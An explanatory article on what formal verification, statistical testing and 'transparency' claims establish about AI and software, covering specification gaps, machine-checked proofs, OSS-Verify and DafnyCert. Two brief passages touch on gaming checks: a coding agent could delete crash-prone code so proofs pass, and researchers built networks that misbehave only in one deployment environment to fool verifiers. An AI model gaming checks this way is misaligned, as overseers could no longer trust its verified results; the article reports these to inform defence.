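# Claims of provable safety, provable correctness and transparency in AI: what formal verification can and cannot establish

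## What do claims of provable safety, provable correctness and transparency say?

Formal verification proves, by mathematical deduction, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists developed the field in the 1980s for hardware and software, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software, according to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Its vocabulary has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers propose "provably safe" AI systems, companies sell AI whose answers are "provably correct", and the word "transparent" appears in product pages, corporate rankings and laws. The meaning of such a claim depends on what someone proved or disclosed, about which system, and under what assumptions. It also depends on the fact that nobody wrote down the rules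 by which modern AI works.

### Written programs and learned systems

A programmer who writes software to approve loans puts a rule in the code to decline an application if monthly debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Another programmer can read that rule, and if an applicant gets a strange answer, someone can trace the path from input to output line by line.

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data. The most common type is the neural network, which underlies chatbots and image recognisers. It takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple fixed function, and repeats this over many layers. Programmers write that scheme and a training procedure, which runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce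 the error, and repeats. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, nobody types in a rule about debt and income, so if the finished network follows one, the rule is somewhere in the weights.

Anyone who holds the weights can print every one of them and watch every intermediate value as the network runs. But these values are often hard to interpret, because a single neuron (one of the sums just described) often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more if they can overlap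 slightly. So a loan network could store "high debt" along one direction and "lives in a certain postcode" along another, each spread over hundreds of neurons. Most neurons would take part in both, so you could learn little about either from a single neuron.

Researchers have to estimate these directions because nobody knows them in advance. Barez and colleagues report that automated tools now extract millions of candidate features from large models, but that there is still a gap between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), work on fully dissecting networks was limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

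Outputs alone don't establish how a network reaches its answers either. Two networks can give the same answers on every test case while one relies on income and the other on a shortcut that happened to work in the test data. A reviewer who doubts the tests of a written program can read its code. Reviewers mostly can't do this with a learned system, which is a large part of why a proof sounds so attractive.

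### Specifications, proofs and verifiers

A proof needs an exact, machine-readable statement of what is to be proven, called the specification, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a first specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers might require only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof that it does so would be valid. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as often as it appeared there. The difference between the specification as written and what people wanted is called the specification gap. More proving does not close this gap, because every proof takes the specification as given.

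One extra clause completes the specification for sorting, but nobody has a clause that does the same for "safe". Tegmark and Omohundro, who are among the most optimistic on this subject, set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

A common specification for image classifiers is narrower still. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state it as follows. Pick one input x\*, and let D be the set of all inputs x within a small distance ε of it, that is, with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε. Let f(x) be the list of margins by which the score of the class that the network gave to x\* exceeds the score of each other class. The statement to prove is:

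for all x in D, f(x) ≥ 0

This means that no change smaller than ε alters the predicted class. A proof covers every point in D, which nobody could do by testing the points one by one. It does not show that the original prediction was right. If the network misclassified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign at x\*, a successful proof guarantees the same mistake throughout D.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle statements of this kind and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because one that always returns "unknown" is sound.

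Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations with formal guarantees, explains that they compute bounds that contain the true values but can be too loose. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the question is whether x − x + 1 is at least 0. The expression always equals 1, so the answer is yes. But a verifier that handles each term separately uses only the fact that x and −x each lie in [−1, 1]. It therefore bounds their sum by [−2, 2], and adding 1 gives [−1, 3]. Because the lower bound is negative, the verifier must return "unknown" even though the statement is true.

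Verifiers are software too, so they have to be tested. The field's annual contest in 2025, summarised in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), included a benchmark in which every property is false and some counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. A verifier that reports any of these properties as "proven" probably has a bug. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes bugs of this kind in a tool for verifying ordinary programs. Each bug made it possible to "prove" a false statement with a harmless-looking program.

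This is why a proof is said to have a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, but that the proof does not itself establish. It includes the verifier and the hardware that runs the verified program. One way to shrink the trusted base is to separate finding a proof from checking it. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and it can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the proof language MetaMath that takes 300 lines of Python. A person can read that much code in an afternoon, and after that it doesn't matter how unreliable or clever the program that found the proof was.

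### The four parts of a claim

These definitions give the form that every complete claim of proof takes:

System S meets specification P under assumptions A, as checked by V.

The article *seL4*, in *Communications of the ACM*, comes close to specifying all four parts in two sentences. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. S is the kernel's implementation in the programming language C. P is an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave. A is the assumption that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The article describes the verification as "machine-checked", and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* names the proof assistant used, Isabelle/HOL. The developers also report that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processors, so A no longer includes the compiler for those processors.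 This is a good claim because a sceptic can dispute each part of it.

Claims about learned systems can easily leave out S, because several objects go by the same name. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described how he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted the algorithm as Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. The proof is about the extracted code, not the network. Even a proof about "the network" may concern a different object from the one in use. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network with exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round their numbers, so the order of operations matters. In double precision, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They used such differences to build networks that misbehave only in a chosen deployment environment, and these networks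 misled every verifier they tried.

The specification varies just as much. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk on the seL4 proofs, Andronick warned that "verified" can mean different things. One developer may use it to mean that a program never divides by zero, and another to mean that all the program's possible behaviours match a full specification.

For V, one project can mix several kinds of checking. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software faults with machine-checked proofs. It uses a panel of language models to audit its specifications and describes the panel's verdicts as "evidence rather than proof".

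"Provably safe" specifies none of the four parts. The system might be a set of weights, a chatbot together with its filters, or a robot with a verified brake. "Safe" is not a specification, and the phrase includes no assumptions or checker. Such a claim is hard to call false because it is too vague.

People use the word "provable" in very different senses. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in his 2023 talk that he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", not persuading a judge. That is the strongest possible sense of the word, and it requires A to include a mathematical description of the physical world that omits nothing relevant. The seL4 developers, who have one of the most thorough proofs in existence, write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Tegmark and Omohundro's paper makes a more careful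 claim than the talk. It defines a provably compliant system as one that "provably meets certain formal specifications", which at least leaves room for P.

Marketing copy is at the other end. *Midas* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported the February launch of a start-up of that name. In BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*, the start-up's president promised that "results are not inferred, argued, or hoped for, but proven", but he did not say which specification they are proven to meet. Some vendors are more specific, such as Lanyon AI (2026), which promises only that its generated code matches "its formal specification".

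### Five kinds of evidence

Behind similar words there may be any of five kinds of evidence.

- A deductive proof covers every case in the specification, given the assumptions. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires, whatever the programs running on top of it do.
- A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often something fails, valid with a stated confidence and only if the sampling assumptions hold. An engineer who draws 3,000 loan applications at random and finds no wrong decision can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below about 0.1 per cent for applications from the same population.
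- A test result is a report of what happened in the cases somebody tried. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk under the same title, reported that AI systems wrote both a program and a valid proof for 82 per cent of tasks in one verification language, Dafny, and 27 per cent in another, Lean.
- A cryptographic record shows which computation ran. A customer who pays for answers from a large model can use one to confirm that the provider did not quietly substitute a cheaper model.
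- An explanation is an account of why a system gave the output it gave. A coding agent tells a developer that its patch is safe because the new code checks the length of the input first.

Tegmark's figures show how easily two of these can be confused. Each success in his experiment came with a deductive proof, but the 82 per cent figure is a test result about the tool that wrote the proofs, and it guarantees nothing about the next task. Similarly, he opens his 2023 talk with making harm physically impossible and ends by asking the law to require at least "quantitative safety bounds", just as drug makers must know what percentage of patients will suffer side effects. That demand is sensible, but a side-effect rate is a statistical guarantee, which allows for some patients being harmed.

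Cryptographic records can cause worse confusion, because they really are proofs. As *zkComposer* (2026) explains, they prove that a response is the correct output of the specified model on the given input, where "correct" means correctly computed. If the loan network wrongly rejects an applicant, the record is still a valid proof that the network rejected her. *Announcing DeepProve*, the vendor Lagrange's launch post for such a tool, promises that the tool makes AI systems act "according to human interest", but this does not follow from anything the tool proves.

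An explanation of a model's output can sound plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation reports what caused the output. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or a later step produces after the output, may not do this. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that people in security work substitute plausible explanations for evidence, for example by passing on a model's claim that its patch fixes a vulnerability.

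The list does not rank the five from good to bad. In *Prove It, Part 1*, a post on Amazon's cloud-computing blog, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) urge start-ups to offer "mathematical certainty, not just probabilistic assurance". A deductive proof is the strongest of the five for the property it covers. But a bank's customers might reasonably care more about a well-measured rate of wrong decisions than about a theorem that tiny changes to an application never reverse the result.

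### Three meanings of "transparent"

"Transparent" is also ambiguous. It commonly means that a system has published documentation, that outsiders can inspect its code and weights, or that a person can understand its reasoning.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures documentation. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile it, scoring AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risks and use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 for the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition. The researchers distinguish openness, which means making a model's weights publicly available, from transparency, which means disclosing significant information about a company's practices. The two go together to some extent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that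 the five developers with open weights outscored the eight with closed weights overall. But three of the open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, scored in the bottom half, and Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Google keeps the weights of Gemini 2.5 closed but published a model card and a technical report for it, though late.

Neither kind of openness makes a model's reasoning understandable. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and it also publishes weights. An outsider can read how IBM built its models and download the weights, but still faces the problem of neurons that respond to several things at once. Reasoning can also be understandable without either kind of openness. A bank that uses the 40 per cent rule from earlier can tell a rejected applicant exactly why it turned her down without publishing its software or any documentation.

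Vendors use the word "transparent" even more loosely. Lagrange advertises cryptographic records as turning AI "from an opaque black box into a transparent, verifiable system". The technique is a zero-knowledge proof. The customer can confirm which model ran, and the proof is designed so that they can check the computation without learning anything about the model's weights. It doesn't describe the model's reasoning or how the company trained it.

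## What does a machine-checked proof establish, and what does it take on trust?

A deductive proof is the only one of the five kinds of evidence that covers every case in its specification. A program small enough to verify by hand shows the value and limits of that coverage.

### A proof about sorting

The specification for sorting from earlier has two clauses. For every list L:

1. no number in sort(L) is smaller than the number before it, and
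2. sort(L) contains exactly the numbers in L, each as often as it appears in L.

The program to verify sorts a list of numbers the way many people sort a hand of cards. Given an empty list, it returns an empty list. Given a longer one, it sets the first number x aside, sorts the rest the same way, and inserts x just before the first number that is at least as large as x, or at the end if there is none.

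The proof uses induction, which means showing that the program is right for the empty list and that, if it is right for all lists of n numbers, it is also right for all lists of n + 1. The empty list is in order and has nothing missing. Given a list of n + 1 numbers, the program sets x aside and sorts the other n, correctly by assumption. It then inserts x after all the smaller numbers and before all those at least as large, so the list is still in order. Inserting x adds one number and removes none, so clause 2 holds as well. The program is therefore right for lists of every length.

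A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write such arguments in a form that a computer can check. Its proof checker, which developers call the kernel, applies logical rules such as induction and needs no built-in knowledge of sorting. If the proof omitted the case where x goes at the end, the kernel would reject it. Freer and Subramanian's Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the proof assistant Lean as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

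If the kernel accepts the proof, the program sorts every list correctly, including lists too long for any computer to store. But the proof establishes only what is in the two clauses, which don't cover speed. This program may need about half a trillion comparisons to sort a million numbers, while better methods need about 20 million.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Machine-checked proof has had its most striking success so far in mathematics. The zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero at every negative even number and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all of those other points have real part 1/2. Checking them one by one could never prove this, because there are infinitely many.

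On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof would be far too long for any human to check if printed, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead. Mint (2026) reports that a day later the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

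A correct proof of the wrong statement still compiles, and the kernel still accepts it, so the statement has to be checked separately. A careless or dishonest author could, for example, state the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros below some enormous height and prove that. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities therefore checked that the problem was formulated correctly and that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it, as well as compiling the code and checking the proof.

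unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib already defined it, and that two independent comparison tools confirmed this. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib the year before, so the specification was written by people other than the one who had to meet it. A comparison tool on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows how such a check can work. It takes one file that states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof and another that is meant to supply the proof, and checks that the statement is unchanged.

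The verifiers also had to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, because an author can add new ones. Someone who added the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have a proof, therefore includes a check for whether the proof uses only the standard axioms. Reservoir lists these as propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. Roughly, they state that two propositions that imply each other are equal, that objects linked by a relation become equal once you group them by that relation, and that you can pick an element from any non-empty collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on these three axioms. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard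 had similarly concluded that an earlier proof of 13 million lines has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

A bug in the checker could still have let an incorrect proof through. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in a little over three. According to Mint, con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers ran these checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the original source files contained malicious code. Reports differ slightly about Lean's own kernel. unwire.hk reports that it replayed all 175,187 modules successfully, while *Гипотеза Римана* (2026)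 lists a replay of the full export as still running on 22 November.

The proof could be wrong now only if several separately written programs had made compatible mistakes. That is stronger evidence than most new theorems get. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Acceptance may take a while. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so people know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand well why.

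### Software has no agreed statement

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis states, although nobody has proved it. Software rarely has such an agreed statement of what to prove. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about companies that want to verify software with AI, points out that the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, whereas somebody must first write down how an application should behave.

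The company Succinct used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, and reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. To know what a mathematical theorem claims, a person may have to read only a few lines, but for a full protocol it can be a thousand lines of Lean.

"Safe" is harder to define formally, because people disagree about what the definition should contain. A hospital might want a chatbot to tell a nurse the lethal dose of a drug so that she stays well below it, but the same answer could be disastrous for another user. Mathlib has no definition of "safe" that would settle the disagreement, and a proof checker's kernel cannot provide one.

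### OSS-Verify

One way around the difficulty is to prove a modest, uncontroversial property, such as that a program doesn't crash. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, announced that they had done this for a large amount of open-source software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project, OSS-Verify, works.

Many open-source developers already use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. To fuzz a library, which is a collection of functions for other programs to use, they write a harness, a short program that feeds these inputs to some of the library's functions. OSS-Verify turns this harness into a specification.

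1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid uses of memory into crashes.
2. OSS-Verify combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
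4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched version.

An agent could make any program crash-free by deleting the code that might crash, so the developers penalise patches, and they log and audit all of them.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, and for every memory layout and every response of the operating system in the model, the program ends normally, without any memory-safety violation or failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing them all is impossible. The theorem also covers the extra checks that some harnesses contain, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original.

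OSS-Verify produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. One of them, in an image decoder, needs an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Fuzzing would be unlikely to find it. The theorem covers inputs only up to 64 MB, but the developers can raise that bound by generating a new statement and repeating the proof.

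The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq, which nobody has to read. What people do have to trust falls into three parts:

- the harness and the exact theorem, which have to capture what "correct" should mean,
- the models of RISC-V and Linux, which have to match real processors and the real operating system,
- Rocq's kernel, together with the compiler, operating system and hardware that it runs on.

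The models cover only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in a single file. Most people run these libraries on other processors and inside larger programs, which the theorem doesn't directly cover.

### A correct proof and a remaining bug

Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore object to using the harness as a specification. Developers write harnesses to push random bytes through a library efficiently, and a typical harness makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the proof covers only that sequence. The researchers illustrate the problem with a small library of their own that lets a program open, read and close a stream of bytes.

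For each open stream, the library stores the stream's total length, cap, and how far the program has read, pos. When a program asks for more bytes than are left, the library should reduce the request to cap − pos, but a bug makes it reduce the request to cap instead.

The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. At that read pos is 0, so cap − pos equals cap and the faulty line gives the right answer. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that the program never crashes on any input up to 64 MB. But another program is allowed to open a 64-byte stream and request 40 bytes twice.

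| | pos before the read | Bytes left | Limit the library applies | Bytes it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 64 | 40, of which 16 lie beyond the end |

Those 16 bytes belong to something else in the computer's memory, and in a real program they could be part of a password.

The proof is correct, but it covers only the library as this particular harness uses it, which is S in the four-part claim. A developer who takes "verified" to describe the library in general has read S too broadly.

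The example is invented, but Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the real libraries for which OSS-Verify's proofs are public. On average, the harnesses call 22.1 per cent of a library's functions, and only 6.5 per cent for cJSON, a library that reads a common data format. Even these figures may overstate how much the proofs cover, since a harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order. But some harnesses clearly cover more than one simple sequence, since the bugs OSS-Verify found include, according to РБК-Украина, an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order of operations on file descriptors. РБК-Украина also reports Anthropic's own warning that each guarantee extends only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in that proof. Both sides seem to agree on what the theorems establish, and the main danger is that readers will take "verified" to mean more than that.

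As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses, which treat their input as a list of instructions. One input might mean "open, read, read, close" and another "open, close, open, read". The harness skips illegal steps, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash there would come from a mistake in the program using the library. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. Their harnesses call 89.3 per cent of functions on average, and the researchers report finding new bugs when they used the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

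However, they have not proven these harnesses and offer them as a challenge to others. A prover can no longer follow one fixed path through the program. It has to find an invariant, a fact that stays true after every legal call. In the example, the invariant is that pos never exceeds cap. The bug violates this when the second read moves pos to 80.

The rules of legal use also have to be right. AI agents extracted them from each library's code and documentation, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the harnesses would have been too large to review properly. Covering more of a library's uses makes the specification longer, and people have to read all of it because it is part of the trusted base.

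### Knowing which rule to prove

Logic bugs are harder to recognise than crashes because the program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow, and often nobody has written the rule down. In December 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether AI models can find such bugs, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs for each bug. The model scored if one of its inputs produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

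One method was the informal correctness proof, an argument that the code is correct which no proof checker examines. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when the model had to work out the rule for itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. When the model reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 11 bugs without the supplied rule and 20 with it. Fuzzing with help from the model found no bugs without the supplied rule and one with it.

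The sample is small, and the models may have remembered some of the bugs rather than found them. When Anthropic asked its models about the bugs without showing them any code, those from Claude Opus 5 onwards recalled at least eight of the ten that were public by the end of 2024. Even so, a rise from 8 to 21 on the same code is hard to explain unless the main obstacle was knowing what the program was supposed to do. This fits the view of Lim and colleagues that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. It's also a problem for plans to have AI systems write and verify their own software, since someone or something still has to supply the rules.

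### Measuring how much a specification leaves open

Experts get specifications wrong too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers provide one service together. The specification of one of them, IronFleet, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. If the network delivered a request to transfer £100 twice, such a system could transfer £200 despite having been verified. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

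Fonseca and colleagues concluded that specifications need testing as well. *DafnyCert* presents a tool for testing the specifications of programs written in the verification language Dafny. It defines a specification as strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some input. For sorting, clause 1 on its own is weak, because it allows the empty list as well as the sorted one. Both clauses together are strong, at least for plain numbers. If a bank sorts loan applications by income, the two clauses together are weak, because two applicants with equal incomes can come out in either order.

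To show that a specification is strong, the tool asks Dafny to prove the following for every permitted input x and all outputs y and z:

if the specification allows both y and z for x, then y = z

DafnyCert shows that a specification is weak by making small changes to the program, keeping the altered versions that still pass verification, and running them until one gives a different output from the original. One function in its data was meant to compute the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but the specification required only that the result not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original function returns 462.

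The benchmark that contains this function labels its specification as strong. Silva and colleagues checked 3,910 verified functions from two such benchmarks and found that 3,323 of their specifications (85 per cent) are weak. Much of this data consists of exercises for evaluating AI tools, so the share may well differ in an operating system. In the hand-labelled benchmark, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and 19 of those 20 marked a weak specification as strong, which makes a proof look better than it is.

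A strong specification can still be the wrong one. "Sort the numbers from largest to smallest" allows exactly one output for every list, but that output is wrong for someone who wanted the smallest first. DafnyCert detects what a specification leaves open, but it can't check whether the specification matches what people meant.

### Where bugs turn up in verified software

The best-known verified systems have taken a lot of work. Lim and colleagues report that the seL4 microkernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Its proofs still rest on the assumptions described earlier, which at first included the correctness of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.

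*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a verified C compiler that dates from 2005, among the first major successes in large-scale software verification. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but some in its front end, which nobody had verified. The specification was also incomplete. Processor instructions often contain a number in a field of fixed width, and according to Silva and colleagues, CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on that width. The model therefore allowed numbers too big for the real instructions.

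The same post describes a very similar result from 2026. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proven parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 GB gives back exactly the original. This theorem alone is weak, because a program that leaves the data unchanged in both directions also satisfies it but saves no space. The programmer who wrote the post removed the proofs and documentation from the code and had a Claude agent attack what was left. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

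One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files. Nobody had proven anything about that part, and a tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. Computers typically do this sum with 64-bit numbers, which go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from 0. If a file sets n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting the memory that follows. A crafted 156-byte file can trigger this, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. It is also a good reason to use checkers such as nanoda on important proofs, because nanoda is written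 in Rust and does not share Lean's runtime.

These cases are evidence in favor of verification. Fuzzers and a capable AI model attacked the verified code and found no bugs in it. The bugs they did find were in places the proofs did not cover, where attackers will also look.

The trusted base also includes the tools people rely on to check other software. In the December tests, according to Help Net Security, informal proofs turned up more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program can run safely inside the operating system's core. They also exposed several dozen faults in the Rust compiler. One fault let the compiler accept a program that reads memory it has already freed, a kind of error that programmers choose Rust largely to prevent.

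Even the developers of a verified system may not be sure what its proofs cover. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype that produces cryptographic records of which model gave which answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three match. Someone has to compare them by hand. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and that a slow reference verifier accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. They also provide a faster C++ verifier for everyday use, and their evidence for it is that it agreed with the slow verifier on every proof they tested.

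## How does a proof differ from testing?

A car might have a safety filter, a small program that commands full braking whenever the measured distance to the car ahead falls below a threshold. An engineer can prove that the filter does this for every distance and speed it could receive. But the proof covers only the command to brake. If the road is icy, the car may still hit the one in front, and a single winter test drive could reveal this even if nobody had thought of ice.

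A proof covers every case within a description of the system, while a test covers a few cases of the real system, including its compiler, hardware and the rest of the trusted base. Each can miss bugs the other catches. Random testing would probably have missed the image-decoder bug that OSS-Verify found, and no proof about lean-zip covered the overflow in Lean's runtime.

Tests leave open what happens in the cases nobody tried. Statistics can partly answer this, under some assumptions.

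### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

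p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The earlier figure of 0.1 per cent for 3,000 loan applications comes from this rule. The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty sets of n trials would end without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they are no more deadly than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. By 2015 Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without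 a death. Under the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 400 years.

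Testing works much better for common failures. Police and hospitals record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same kind of claim. As a system gets safer, its failures become rarer and its safety becomes harder to measure.

### Why nobody can test for extreme reliability

Aircraft must meet a far stricter standard than cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They point out that a critical system at this level still has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft is likely to have many such systems.

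In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

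Faster testing helps only in some cases. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time drops to about 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second, so tests at that speed would save no time. Many AI systems are easier to test quickly, since a company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and checking a long piece of advice or code may take much longer than producing it.

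Fixing bugs as they appear lowers a program's failure rate, but with diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and leave the rare ones. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the falling failure rate using data from six programs. For one of them, the trend reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

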